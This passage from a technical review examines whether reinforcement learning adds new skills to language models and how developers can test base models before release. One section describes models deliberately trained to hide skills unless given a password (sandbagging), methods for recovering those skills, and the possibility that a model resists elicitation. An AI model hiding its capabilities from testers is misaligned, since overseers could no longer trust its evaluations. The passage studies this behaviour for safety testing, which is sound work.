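| Imitating its own correct answers to two-function problems | 15% | At most 2.6% |
| RL on two-function problems | 64% | 27% |

The model had never practised combining three functions, or combining the functions used in the test. Its success rate on combinations of four functions also rose, from 1% to about 15%. So RL taught the model a way of combining functions that worked beyond the training problems, but only when those problems required combining functions.

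Yuan and colleagues also compared the starting model with the model after RL over many attempts. On problems with one or two functions, the gap between them narrowed as attempts increased, as Yue and colleagues had also found. On problems with five functions, the gap widened from 4 percentage points at one attempt to about 25 at 1,024. Yuan and colleagues take this widening as clear evidence of a new skill.

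A gap that widens with more attempts does refute the solvability claim for a tester limited to about a thousand attempts, but sharpening can also produce such a gap. Suppose RL raises the success rate on every problem from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 1,000. The gap is then 0.1 percentage points at one attempt and about 63 points at 1,024, and it almost disappears by a million. The curves alone therefore can't show whether the starting model lacked the skill or used it extremely rarely.

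The model's mistakes show more clearly what changed. On three-function problems, more than half of the starting model's failures came from ignoring the nesting altogether, for instance by applying only one function. After RL on two-function problems, the model no longer made this mistake, and most of its errors came from applying a single function wrongly. The earlier fine-tuning may have caused the original problem, because 116,000 examples with one function each could have taught the model to stop after one.

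A tester might have got around that habit without RL. A short program could prompt the model to apply one function, then pass the result back with the next function. At 90% accuracy per function, which is about what the model reached after RL on single functions, this would solve 73% of three-function problems if the errors were independent. The true figure would probably be lower, since some functions produce strings much longer than those in the training examples.

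The skill also carried over to Countdown, a task in which the model must combine given numbers with arithmetic to reach a target. Yuan and colleagues taught one version of the model the basic skills for both Countdown and the string functions, then applied RL only to strings. Before RL, it solved about 17% of Countdown problems with three numbers. RL on single string functions raised this to about 20%, and RL that included two-function problems raised it to 35%. A model with the same string training but no basic Countdown skills failed completely. The evidence so far comes from one pair of puzzles, but if this happens in practical fields too, an outsider who has no verifier for a dangerous task might improve a model's performance on it by training on a harmless one.

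Krishnamurthy, Huang and Rajaraman (2026) describe their result in *Select and Improve* as "in tension" with this. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on 2,048 worked examples of arithmetic on 11 numbers with scrambled names. They then applied RL to chains of three to five problems, in which each answer feeds into the next problem. RL produced large gains when the worked examples included two-part chains, but none when they included only separate problems, although the model could solve the individual parts.

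The two results may conflict less than they seem to, because RL began at different levels of difficulty. Yuan and colleagues started with two functions, where even the imitation-trained model succeeded 15% of the time. Krishnamurthy and colleagues started with chains of at least three parts. A random guess among 11 numbers is right 9% of the time, so about 53% of groups of eight guesses would contain at least one correct answer. If the model seldom solved a whole chain properly, much of the reward would have gone to lucky guesses, and the model would have learned nothing from them about combining steps.

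The natural test would have been RL on two-part chains without any worked examples of them. Krishnamurthy and colleagues didn't run it, so it's unclear whether their model needed to see combined examples or only needed an easier place to start. Compared with Yuan and colleagues, they also used a smaller model and about a thousand training problems instead of 50,000, and they added a KL penalty.

Most of these studies agree that practising the parts of a task is usually not enough to learn the whole. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared RL on single operations, such as inserting an item into a list, with RL on sequences of operations. Training on sequences improved both kinds of task, while training on single operations often improved those but did little for sequences. This pattern held for three models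 with 4 to 8 billion parameters. It was most extreme on a task where the model had to work on separate branches and then merge the results. All versions of the model could do the individual operations almost perfectly, but the score of the version trained only on them fell to nearly zero as the problems grew.

He and colleagues explain this with a bound. If a model makes errors at a rate ε on the single operations it practised, its chance of failing a task with T steps is at most

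C · ε

where C measures how well the practice covered the situations that arise in the longer task. C is at least T, provided the model has some chance of getting through each step without a mistake. With ε = 1% and 30 steps, the best possible bound is 30%. If some situation in the long task is four times rarer in practice than it should be, C is 120, and the bound exceeds 100% and guarantees nothing. Merging branches can create situations that never occur in single operations, so even perfect accuracy on the parts doesn't ensure success on the whole.

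This qualifies the earlier 30-step calculation, which assumed that a model trained on each step separately could then perform them in sequence. An outsider may need to add some practice on joined steps. Such practice can be easy to produce. *Composition-RL* (2026) makes harder problems for RL by joining existing ones, according to He and colleagues. The bouncing-ball programs show that separate practice is sometimes enough. Sun and colleagues think code is easier to combine because the model can merge two working modules, whereas a combined mathematics problem may need a new line of reasoning.

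### Practice slightly beyond the model's reach

Krishnamurthy and colleagues also varied the difficulty of the RL problems. Some problems in their scrambled arithmetic ask for the result of a calculation, which is easiest to find by working forwards. Others give the result and ask for the starting number, which is easiest to find by working backwards. They fine-tuned three versions of the model on problems with two to five steps, using worked examples of one method or both, and tested them on problems with six to nine steps:

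| Training | Forwards only | Backwards only | Both methods |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worked examples | 57.0% | 24.5% | 47.0% |
| Worked examples, then RL on 2–5 steps | 48.0% | 18.4% | 60.0% |
| Worked examples, then RL on 6–9 steps | 58.3% | 50.8% | 95.7% |

RL on problems no harder than the worked examples made both single-method versions worse on the longer problems. RL on the longer problems more than doubled the success rate of the version that worked backwards. The version that knew both methods did best, mainly because it quickly learnt which method suited which problem.

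RL never led a model to discover the method it hadn't been shown. On longer problems that asked for the starting number, the forwards-only version scored 10.7% before RL and 11.0% after it, barely better than guessing. Krishnamurthy and colleagues conclude that RL mostly selects and improves methods that a model already has. But their runs lasted at most 1,000 steps, and Abdulsalam and colleagues saw shortcuts begin to spread only after about 5,000. An outsider could also supply the missing method in a few thousand worked examples instead of relying on RL to find it, much as the curriculum method of Cai and colleagues uses a teacher's solutions.

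*On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* (Zhang, Neubig and Yue, 2025) studies the same question in another controlled setting. According to Krishnamurthy and colleagues, Zhang et al. found that RL strengthens a model's reasoning and extends it to harder problems when the training problems are slightly harder than those in pretraining. RL therefore seems to add most on problems where the model fails often but not always.

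In all the successful experiments above, the model could already do the parts of the task, and training rewarded progress before it could do the whole. The reward came from partial credit in Manufactoria, from two-function problems in the string task and, in the rewriting task, from easy problems, which made up 60% of the mixture. The PREPEND family shows that these conditions don't guarantee success, and researchers have tested them on only a few tasks.

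For a developer, these results mean that the same score of zero on a dangerous task can carry very different risks. If the model can do most of the steps, or its failed attempts get part of the way, RL might raise the score a lot. If it lacks the component skills, RL alone is much less likely to help, and the remaining protection depends on how hard it would be for an outsider to teach those skills. Yuan and colleagues taught 25 new functions with examples that the model itself had generated from their definitions. An outsider with a good textbook or a stronger model might do something similar in a real field.

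### From invented tasks to dangerous ones

An invented task can refute the general claim that RL never takes a model beyond what heavy sampling reveals, but it can't show how often RL would do so in biology or cybersecurity. Sun and colleagues chose a task that the starting model couldn't do and then looked for a recipe that would teach it, so the rise from 0% to 100% doesn't indicate how much margin a developer should add to a test result. A large base model was also trained on a lot of text about real sciences, and may already combine that knowledge more readily than a small model combines meaningless functions. RL could then add less than it did in these experiments, but it could also add more, since the large model has more knowledge to combine.

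The verifiers in these experiments were also unusually good. A program could mark hundreds of thousands of answers correctly at almost no cost, and could often generate as many new problems as the researchers wanted. Some kinds of computer intrusion can be checked almost as easily, because a simulated network can reward the model for each machine it reaches. A program cannot check attempts to grow a pathogen nearly as easily, and a failed culture may reveal little about which step went wrong. Sun and colleagues expect that simulations, marking schemes and step-by-step checkers will let RL make similar progress in science, but they tested only programming tasks. Training in a poor simulator could also teach the model to exploit the simulator's errors.

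Yuan and colleagues acknowledge that real skills are harder to separate than their string functions and combine in more varied ways. A developer can list the 25 functions in an artificial task but may not know all the skills that a real attack requires, so a test of the separate skills could miss an important one. Some important knowledge can't be written down as an answer, such as the practical experience needed to notice that an experiment is going wrong. A small test by He and colleagues, in which a model had to make several software calls to satisfy one request, is an early step towards realism. Training on single calls again carried over poorly to requests that needed several, while training on those requests improved performance on both. But each call was simple, and a program could check the final answer immediately.

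## Heavy sampling as a test of a base model

The first half of the proposed test involves no training. The tester gives the base model each dangerous task hundreds or thousands of times and counts the successes. What the tester can learn about later RL from this count depends on who grades the answers and how the number of samples compares with the number of rollouts in the later run.

If a tester draws *n* answers to a problem and *c* are correct, the estimator introduced earlier, 1 − C(n−c, k)/C(n, k), gives exactly the true pass@k when averaged over many repeated tests, as long as *n* is at least *k*. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021) shows that substituting c/n for *p* in the formula for pass@k instead gives consistently low estimates. For example, if a model's true success rate is 1 in 1,024, its true pass@1,024 is about 63%, but substituting c/n from 1,024 answers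 gives 47% on average.

The estimate for a single problem can still be far off. If *n* equals *k*, it can only be 0% or 100%. *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models* (Kazdan, Sullivan and colleagues, 2025) also proves that for a problem with both right and wrong answers, the estimate at one value of *k* determines the estimate at every other. The whole curve comes from one number, *c*, so it looks smooth even when there are few successes.

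### Tasks that nobody can mark cheaply

Pass@k assumes a perfect verifier. For laboratory instructions, the only reliable check may be an experiment. Nobody will run 1,024 experiments per task, so the tester will probably use a quick substitute, such as another model grading against a marking scheme.

When a model is sampled many times on a task, even a low rate of marking errors can produce more false successes than real ones. Suppose one answer in a thousand is correct, and the marker accepts every correct answer and 1% of the wrong ones. Out of 1,024 answers, it will accept about one correct answer and ten wrong ones. If the model can't do the task at all, the marker will still almost certainly accept at least one wrong answer. To keep the chance of any false success in 1,024 answers below 5%, the marker would have to accept fewer than 1 in 20,000 wrong answers.

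Best-of-n needs only a way to choose among the samples, such as majority voting, which Kazdan and colleagues mention for answers that can't be verified. Majority voting picks the most common answer, so it will almost never pick one that appears once in a thousand samples.

The choice between the two measures depends on the threat. Best-of-n with a realistic selector estimates what someone could do with the base model as released. Pass@k is the better guide to later RL, because RL might turn a rare correct answer into the usual one. But an outsider who trains directly on laboratory tasks has to mark far more answers than the tester, so expensive marking also hinders the outsider's training.

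A tester who already knows a correct answer can calculate how likely the model is to write it, without sampling or marking any answers. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) did this for Claude models and a particular harmful sentence in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*. The calculation takes a single pass through the model and can detect probabilities far too small to show up in samples. But it misses answers that give the same information in different words, so it suits short key facts better than long instructions.

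### What a run of failures rules out

Setting the chance that all *n* attempts fail, (1 − p)^n, to 5% gives the highest success rate that the failures leave plausible at 95% confidence:

p_max = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

For 1,024 failures, the limit is about 0.3%, or 1 in 342. A problem at this limit is well within reach of training with large groups:

| Attempts, all failed | Highest plausible success rate | Chance that a group of 512 rollouts contains a success at that rate |
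|---|---|---|
| 64 | 1 in 22 | Almost 100% |
| 256 | 1 in 86 | Over 99% |
| 1,024 | 1 in 342 | 78% |
| 8,192 | 1 in 2,735 | 17% |
| 30,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 5% |

Combining results from many tasks lowers the upper limit on the average success rate, but not the limit for each task. If a model fails all 1,024 attempts at each of 100 tasks, its average success rate is probably below 0.003%. One task could still have a success rate of 0.29%, with the other 99 at zero. The limit also applies only to the prompt and sampling settings that the tester used.

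### The same problem in testing and in training

Suppose a base model solves a problem once in 10,000 attempts. A test of 1,024 samples will miss this ability about 90% of the time. A training run that visits the problem 100 times, with 512 rollouts per visit as in BroRL, should produce about five successes, which the updates can reinforce.

| Success rate | Chance that 1,024 samples include a success | Expected successes in 100 groups of 512 | Expected groups with a success |
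|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 99.997% | 512 | 99 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 64% | 51 | 40 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 10% | 5 | 5 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 1% | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Five successes may not be enough. In *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed*, Sanchez-Corcuera, Zulaika and colleagues (2026) trained small models from scratch on 9 million text games. In a typical game, a key usually opens a chest, but occasionally the lock has changed and only a hammer works. After the key fails twice, switching to the hammer is more likely to work. They varied how often the training games showed this switch, then applied GRPO.

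Of 210 runs, 53 learnt to switch for all nine rules in the test and 138 for none. The best predictor of learning was the expected number of groups in which at least one rollout switched and won, which the researchers could calculate before training. The chance of learning was 10% with 10 such groups, 50% with about 35, and 90% with 80. RL would therefore rarely learn the problem with a success rate of 1 in 10,000. It would have a roughly even chance of learning the problem with a rate of 1 in 1,000, which the test finds 64% of the time. So for a single isolated problem, RL needs about the same success rate to learn it as the test needs to find it.

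Training has an advantage when many problems share a skill. The successful runs learnt a general habit of trying the other tool, and in one run this habit spread even to a rule on which the run had never tried the hammer. If seven related problems each produce five successful groups, the total is 35. Repetition also helps. With the same total number of groups, 6 of 10 runs succeeded when they saw each problem once, and all 10 succeeded when they saw each problem 32 times.

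A trial run may also fail because it was too short. At the settings where the switch was rarest, none of 90 runs learnt it, and RL made it even rarer. When the researchers multiplied the budget by four or eight at one of these settings, 15 of 20 runs learnt the switch.

These results suggest a way to choose the size of a test. A run with a million rollouts on related problems produces 35 successes if the success rate is about 1 in 29,000. To rule out that rate, a tester needs about 86,000 failures across the same kind of problem, or 9% of the number of rollouts. For a run the size of ProRL, the tester needs about two million failures. But the threshold of 35 comes from one kind of game and models with at most 85 million parameters, and changing only the learning rate or the optimiser could double or triple it. Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues could not run the experiment on a seven-billion-parameter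 model because it did not play whole games reliably.

*Primitives and Paths* (Qu, 2026) describes a test that missed an ability. Qu taught three small models two operations on strings of digits, such as moving the first digit to the end, but never showed them sequences that mixed the two. Before RL, all three models performed each operation almost perfectly, but none solved any of 150 mixed test problems in 64 attempts at each. RL then raised Gemma-3-1B's average first-attempt success rate to 47.6% but left the other two, both Qwen models, at zero.

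The difference arose because the test included too few problems. According to the training logs, Gemma had solved 6 of the 2,000 training problems at least once in 64 attempts before RL. If 0.3% of problems are solvable in this way, a set of 150 contains none about 64% of the time. A tester should therefore sample from a family of problems about as large as the one an outsider could train on.

Testing the steps separately would not have helped, because all three models did equally well on them. Such tests can also miss skills. Qu trained other versions on data where the second operation appeared only within sequences. These models almost always failed when asked to perform it alone, but those trained on 300 such examples occasionally solved whole problems, and RL raised their first-attempt scores from below 1% to between 17% and 40%.

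### Forecasts from small samples

Drawing 30,000 answers to every question takes a lot of compute, so researchers have tried to predict rare successes from fewer samples. For each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, Jones and colleagues generated 100,000 prompts and calculated each one's chance of producing a particular harmful answer. They then used 100 to 1,000 of the prompts to forecast the highest chance among 10,000 to 90,000 others.

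The method converts each probability *p* into a score, −ln(−ln p). Among the most effective prompts, the highest score in a set of *n* prompts rises roughly in a straight line with ln n. The method fits this line to the ten highest scores in the small sample and extends it. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, and too low 34% of the time. Some misses were very large, which brought the average error to a factor of about 50. A simpler method that assumed the scores followed a bell curve gave forecasts that were too low 72% of the time.

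A tester could use this to estimate how much better a model would do with the best prompt that thousands of outsiders might find. The estimate assumes that their prompts resemble the tester's. It also assumes that the model's weights stay the same, so it can't predict the effect of RL.

Kazdan and colleagues forecast pass@k for a whole set of problems. They assume that success rates across the set follow a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1 with two parameters, α and β. After fitting these to the observed successes and failures, they calculate

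pass@k = 1 − B(α, β + k) / B(α, β)

where B is the beta function. They also spend more of their samples on the hardest problems.

The researchers compared forecasts from their method and older ones with results from 10,000 real samples per problem, in mathematics, programming and attempts to get round safety training. Their method was the most accurate overall, and for some models its mean squared error was more than ten times lower than that of older methods. One older method, which fits a straight line to the logarithms of pass@k and *k*, sometimes predicted scores above 100%. Another consistently underestimated pass@k at large *k*, which is the more dangerous error when the forecast is used as a ceiling. In a simulation with 64 problems, the new method needed only 256 samples in total to predict pass@1,000 to within about 0.2 percentage points, while the method that underestimated pass@k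 was off by about 17 points. However, the simulated success rates followed a beta distribution, as the new method assumes.

The forecasts are weakest for the hardest problems. At large *k*, the share of unsolved problems falls roughly in proportion to k^−α. If 40% of problems remain unsolved after 1,000 attempts, the share after a million is about 10% for α = 0.2 and 5% for α = 0.3. The method also assumes that every problem can eventually be solved. Kazdan and colleagues show that if half the problems are impossible, the forecasts are too high unless the tester samples the hard problems heavily. They could not test success rates below 1 in 10,000 with their data.

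Predicting the effect of RL on particular problems is harder. Duan (2026), in *What Will Post-Training Fix?*, compared 18 post-trained versions of two 1.5-billion-parameter models on mathematics problems that the starting model had solved at least once but in fewer than about 10% of attempts. Runs from the same starting model tended to improve on the same problems, so the gains were largely predictable in principle. But measures available before training, including the starting model's success rate and the probability it gave to a correct solution, explained only 30% of the predictable variation for one model and 24% for the other.

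An existing RL checkpoint of the same model predicted the gains from a new run better than all the earlier measures combined. The correlation between the checkpoint's gains and the new run's was 0.52 for one starting model and 0.34 for the other, compared with 0.33 and 0.17 for the combined measures. A checkpoint of a different model would help much less, because the gains of the two starting models had a correlation of only 0.25. The developer of a new base model will have no RL checkpoint of it without doing some RL first. Duan also left out the problems that the starting model never solved, and a safety ceiling depends most on those problems.

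The same base-model score can lead to different results after RL, depending on the training recipe. *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* reports that RL applied directly to a pretraining checkpoint raised both pass@1 and pass@32, while SFT followed by RL mainly sharpened the model.

### Sampling that rivals RL

Better sampling can close much of the gap between a base model and its RL-trained version, without any training or selector. Karan and Du (2025), in *Reasoning with Sampling*, developed a method called power sampling. If the base model gives a complete answer *y* the probability q(y), the method aims to draw answers in proportion to

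q(y)^α

They used α = 4, so an answer that was twice as likely as another becomes 16 times as likely.

Lowering the temperature sharpens each choice of token separately, which can favour the wrong opening. Suppose a model can begin a solution in two ways. The first leads to one answer, which has a probability of 40%, and the second leads to two answers, which have a probability of 30% each. At a temperature of 1/4, the model chooses the second opening 84% of the time, because its total probability is higher. Power sampling chooses the first opening 61% of the time, because it leads to the most likely complete answer.

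Exact power sampling would require adding up the probabilities of every possible answer. Karan and Du approximate it by writing an answer in blocks of up to 192 tokens. After each block, the program picks a random point in the text so far, rewrites everything after it, and accepts or rejects the new version based on its probability under the base model. It does this ten times before starting the next block.

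They compared the results with GRPO training on mathematics problems:

| Model and benchmark | Ordinary sampling | Low temperature | Power sampling | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, MATH500 | 49.6% | 69.0% | 74.8% | 78.5% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, HumanEval (programming) | 32.9% | 51.2% | 57.3% | 53.7% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, GPQA (science) | 27.8% | 35.3% | 38.9% | 39.9% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, MATH500 | 49.8% | 62.8% | 70.6% | 74.0% |
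| Phi-3.5-mini-instruct, HumanEval | 21.3% | 58.5% | 73.2% | 13.4% |

On MATH500, power sampling came within four points of GRPO for both Qwen models. Lowering the temperature alone produced most of the improvement. The programming results are weaker evidence, because GRPO training had used only mathematics and had made Phi worse at programming, whereas an outsider who wanted to improve a model's programming would have trained it on programming.

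On MATH500, power sampling generated about nine times as many tokens as an ordinary answer needs. The newer *Power-SMC* (2026) ran 7 to 40 times faster and did at least as well in 13 of 16 combinations of model and benchmark. *Sample Where You Struggle* (Guo, Guo and colleagues, 2026) saves computation by rewriting mainly where the model is uncertain.

The method did less well on harder problems. *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (2026) tested it on Qwen3-4B-Base with 120 AIME questions. On the 30 questions from 2025, it scored 13.8%, about the same as always choosing the most likely token (13.3%). On the 90 older questions, it scored 10.0%, slightly below the simpler method's 11.1%. The share of responses without a final answer rose from 12.2% to 22.4%.

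Power sampling is useful in a safety test because it can improve the base model's score on tasks that nobody can mark during sampling. But it only helps if correct answers are already among the model's more likely ones. If a correct answer has a probability of 1 in 10,000 and a particular wrong answer has 1 in 100, power sampling takes the wrong answer from 100 times as likely to 100 million times as likely. RL with a verifier would instead favor the correct answer. Karan and Du also found that on MATH500 power sampling solved no more problems than ordinary sampling once both had many attempts. A low score from power sampling therefore doesn't show that RL would fail.

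### When every model fails the test

Taking more samples makes a tester less likely to miss an ability, but it can also push the estimated ceiling so high that the test no longer separates dangerous models from harmless ones. *Planning In Natural Language Improves LLM Search For Code Generation* (2024) uses an example with two sets of success rates on three problems. If they belong to two models, the scores change with *k* as follows:

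| Model | Success rates on the three problems | pass@1 | pass@100 | pass@10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.1%, 70%, 90% | 53% | 70% | 100% |
| B | 5%, 10%, 25% | 13% | 99.8% | 100% |

Model A is far more reliable on two of the problems, but Model B overtakes it after 11 attempts. By 10,000 attempts, their scores are the same. A developer who refuses to release any model with a pass@10,000 above 50% would reject both models, and would also reject one that solves each problem once in a thousand attempts.

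A model that guesses at random on four-option questions will get about 99% of them right at least once in 16 attempts. Even an untrained model would therefore fail a multiple-choice safety test, so heavy sampling needs tasks on which a lucky guess is very unlikely.

A smaller *k* would separate the models again, but it would also miss more of the rare abilities that RL can reinforce. Reporting how many tasks fall within each range of success rates avoids choosing a single *k*. At pass@100,000, a task with a success rate of 1 in 10 and a task with a rate of 1 in 10,000 both count as solved. In ordinary RL with groups of eight samples, 57% of groups would contain at least one success on the first task, compared with 0.08% on the second.

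The developer can also run the same test on older open-weight models. If one that outsiders have been training for years reaches the same pass@10,000 score, the new model's score alone is no reason to withhold it.

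## Fine-tuning as a test of a base model

In the second half of the proposed test, the developer changes the base model's weights by fine-tuning it on examples of a dangerous task, then measures how well it does on similar tasks. A few examples can fix the failures that make a base model look weak, by teaching it to answer a question instead of adding more questions, to show its working, and to apply knowledge from pretraining that it rarely used before. A few thousand examples may also teach it new facts and methods.

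A ceiling can count gains from bringing out a skill the model already has as well as gains from teaching it a new one, but a developer who wants to know why the score rose needs to distinguish them. Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026) point out in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* that people with few resources may be able to bring out an existing skill, while teaching a new one takes more information. The model's score before training can be the same in both cases.

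They propose to distinguish the two by counting bits. As the model trains, the tester records how well it predicts each correct answer just before learning from it. An answer to which the model gives probability *p* costs log₂(1/p) bits. The excess description length is

EDL = Σ ℓ_i − n · L

where ℓ_i is the cost of answer *i*, *n* is the number of training examples and L is the average cost of a new answer once training has finished.

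For example, suppose two models start by guessing at random on four-option questions, so that each answer takes 2 bits to encode. After 1,000 examples, both have reached 0.2 bits per answer. The first reached that level after ten examples, so its EDL is 10 × 1.8, or 18 bits. The second improved steadily over all 1,000, and its EDL is about 900 bits. The first model probably had the skill already. *Bits That Count* reports that when training brings out an existing skill, a few bits in a single example are often enough to reach much of a model's best performance.

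Learning the answer format also produces a quick early gain, so a low EDL doesn't prove that the model already had the skill. When the skill is already there, the score levels off after a few examples and the tester can see its limit. If the model is still learning, its score may keep rising with more data, and a tester who runs out of examples before it levels off will set the ceiling too low.

### Models trained to hide a skill

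When fine-tuning fails to improve a model, the tester can't easily tell whether the model lacks the skill or the method was too weak. In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) solved this problem by deliberately hiding skills. They trained models with about seven billion parameters to answer well when the prompt contained a password, and to imitate a much weaker model when it didn't. They then tried to restore the hidden skills without the password.

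The main tasks were writing programs, solving competition mathematics problems, explaining mistakes in code and answering MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions. On the first three, which need long answers, a single good demonstration often restored most of the hidden skill. MMLU took a few hundred demonstrations, perhaps because a one-letter answer contains much less information than a full solution.

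In mathematics, the score stayed low when the researchers put worked examples in the prompt, paraphrased the password or tried two simple jailbreaks, which are prompts meant to get round a model's training. But fine-tuning on one locked subject usually restored the skill in the others, even when each had its own password. Fine-tuning on a subject that had never been locked did little.

Greenblatt and colleagues also tried RL, with rewards for correct answers and no demonstrations. In one method, expert iteration, the model answered 640 problems, the researchers fine-tuned it on 64 of the best answers, and they repeated this 50 times, using 32,000 answers in total. The method restored most of the skill in programming and in explaining code, provided that the weak model sometimes succeeded to begin with.

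RL did worse on mathematics problems when the locked model was imitating Pythia-1B, a small model that is very bad at them. It failed when the locked model had learnt to write random tokens. The model had the skill in these cases, but showed too little of it for RL to reinforce. A tester who has even a few good demonstrations should therefore use them before trying RL.

Natural skills may be harder to bring out than password-locked ones. The locked models were trained to perform well with the password, so the hidden skill was ready to use. In a separate experiment with very small models, those that learnt the lock during their original training needed two to four times as many demonstrations to recover the skill as those that learnt it through later fine-tuning. Password-locked models also can't show how much new skill further training might add, because the experiment measures the recovery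 of an existing skill.

Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, tested a larger model, Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, in a contest between two teams. The first team made five models, some of them locked, and gave them distracting habits such as switching languages. The second team had to identify the locked ones. Training on one correct demonstration of the test task restored full performance in every locked model. Demonstrations from tasks on which a model was not locked did not work, as Greenblatt and colleagues had also found.

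Even with training, the second team classified only two of the five models correctly, in part because training sometimes improved the unlocked models too. These improvements are false alarms in a search for hidden skills, but they help a tester set a ceiling on what a model can do. *The Elicitation Game* (Hofstätter et al., 2025), which Taylor and colleagues cite, also examined whether testers can restore skills in password-locked models.

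Two papers try to restore hidden skills without training the model. *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities* (2026) uses about 40 pairs of honest and evasive responses to find how the model's internal activity differs between them, and applies the honest pattern. For password-locked models, the honest responses come from using the password, which a real tester wouldn't have. *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (2026) avoids the need for a password by writing the start of the answer for the model, which restores part of the skill and provides a substitute for honest responses.

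Both papers include a harder case, circuit-broken models, whose training altered their internal activity as well as their answers. A capable model might also resist RL meant to bring out its skills. Taylor and colleagues caution that results from password-locked models may not apply to a model that adapts to the test.

### How much of RL a small change can reproduce

If RL mostly brings out skills the base model already has, a far smaller change to that model should produce much of the same gain. Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025), in *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, tested this without changing the base model's weights. They used nine pairs of base and trained models, in which four of the trained models came from RL, four from distillation and one from both.

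For each pair, a sparse autoencoder sorted the sentences in the trained model's reasoning into 5 to 15 kinds, such as checking a result. For each kind, the researchers then found a steering vector, a fixed pattern that makes that kind of step more likely when added to the base model's internal activity. They ran both models side by side on new problems. When the models disagreed about the next token, the trained model's activity determined which vector to add to the base model.

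Steering recovered about 76% of the gap between the base models and their RL-trained versions, averaged over three mathematics benchmarks, but only 11% for the distilled models. Venhoff and colleagues conclude that RL mainly teaches a model when to use steps it already knows, while distillation teaches new ones. They concede that the low figure for distillation could come from poor steering vectors.

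On MATH500, the share recovered was lower for the larger RL-trained models:

| Base model | Base score | Steered | RL-trained | Share of the gap recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 27.3% | 36.2% | 36.6% | 95% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 39.1% | 55.2% | 58.6% | 83% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 63.9% | 75.7% | 87.6% | 50% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 61.1% | 81.8% | 95.8% | 60% |

Steering recovered about 90% of the gap for the two larger models on the easier GSM8K problems, but only about half on a second set of competition problems. On MATH500, the largest model with steering still scored 14 points below its RL-trained version. Safety testers care most about large models and hard tasks, so the 76% average is too optimistic for their purposes.

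Steering also can't be used before release, because it needs the trained model both to find the vectors and to choose when to apply them. When Venhoff and colleagues instead picked the kind of step at random for two of the RL pairs, the share recovered fell from about 77% to between 20% and 28%. Some of what RL taught therefore enters the steered model through the trained model's choices, so the experiment doesn't measure what the base model could do alone.

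The part of RL's effect that steering doesn't reproduce may also take longer to learn. Du and colleagues had matched a short RL run by strengthening features related to formatting. They found that about 86% of the increase in those features came within the first 50 updates, while reasoning improved more slowly.

Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, ran RL itself but let it change very little. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a common way to make fine-tuning cheaper, leaves a weight matrix W as it is and trains a small correction to it. For large models, even this usually means training millions of numbers. Their method, TinyLoRA, uses

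W′ = W + U S (v₁P₁ + … + v_uP_u) Vᵀ

The matrices U, S and V come from W, and the P matrices are random and fixed. Training adjusts only the numbers v₁ to v_u, which many weight matrices can share.

Training just 13 parameters (26 bytes) with RL raised Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's accuracy on GSM8K from 76% to 91%. SFT with the same 13 parameters reached only 83%. Morris and colleagues suggest that SFT needs more parameters because it learns the wording of each demonstration along with the method, while RL learns only from whether answers were correct.

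The gain of 15 points probably includes some effect of the test's settings. In the paper's comparison across six benchmarks, which takes its untrained scores from another study, the same model starts at 88.2% on GSM8K and reaches 91.8% with 13 trained numbers. The averages for all six benchmarks give a better idea of how much a small update can do:

| Starting model | Untrained | 196 numbers trained | 100,352 numbers trained | All weights trained |
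|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 40.3% | 53.2% | 54.6% | 55.2% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 37.2% | 43.7% | 55.0% | 59.5% |

Training 196 parameters gave the instruction-tuned model 87% of the gain from full training. It gave Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a base model, only 29%, and even training 100,352 parameters left a fifth of the gain missing. The second result is more relevant to a developer about to release a base model.

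An update of 26 bytes can't hold much mathematics, so most of the knowledge must already have been in the model. Morris and colleagues suggest that training may mainly have changed the model's style, for example by making its answers longer. They tested only mathematics. Llama models needed about ten times as many trained parameters as Qwen models to reach the same performance. *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* reports a similar result for fine-tuning, in which training 10 to 100 randomly chosen parameters recovered up to half of the performance gap.

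These results support the view that RL often relies on knowledge the base model already has, but they don't bound the risk. A tiny update that holds little new information can still make a dangerous skill reliable, and such an update is very easy to share.

### The limits of imitation

SFT minimises

−Σ ln π(y_t | x, earlier tokens)

where y_t is each token of the demonstrated answer to problem *x*. A perfect copy of the demonstrator would have the lowest expected loss, even if the demonstrator makes mistakes. If the testers' solutions are right 60% of the time, a perfect copy will be right 60% of the time too. RL has no such target, because it rewards any answer that the verifier accepts.

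Greenblatt and colleagues saw this limit when they trained their locked models on answers from Llama-7B, a weaker model. The locked models became better than Llama-7B, probably because they failed to copy all its mistakes, but often stayed far below their hidden ability. More demonstrations did not close the gap. The researchers say this weakens the conclusions from evaluations such as Anthropic's tests of Claude 3. In those tests, Anthropic brought out the model's skills in cybersecurity and in chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons by fine-tuning it on demonstrations from an earlier Claude model.

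For the task of explaining mistakes in code, the researchers had improved the hidden skill with a method related to RL, which trains a model to prefer the better of two of its own answers. Fine-tuning on good reference explanations never restored that level of skill, but fine-tuning on the improved model's own explanations did. A developer testing a base model before release has no such improved model to supply explanations.

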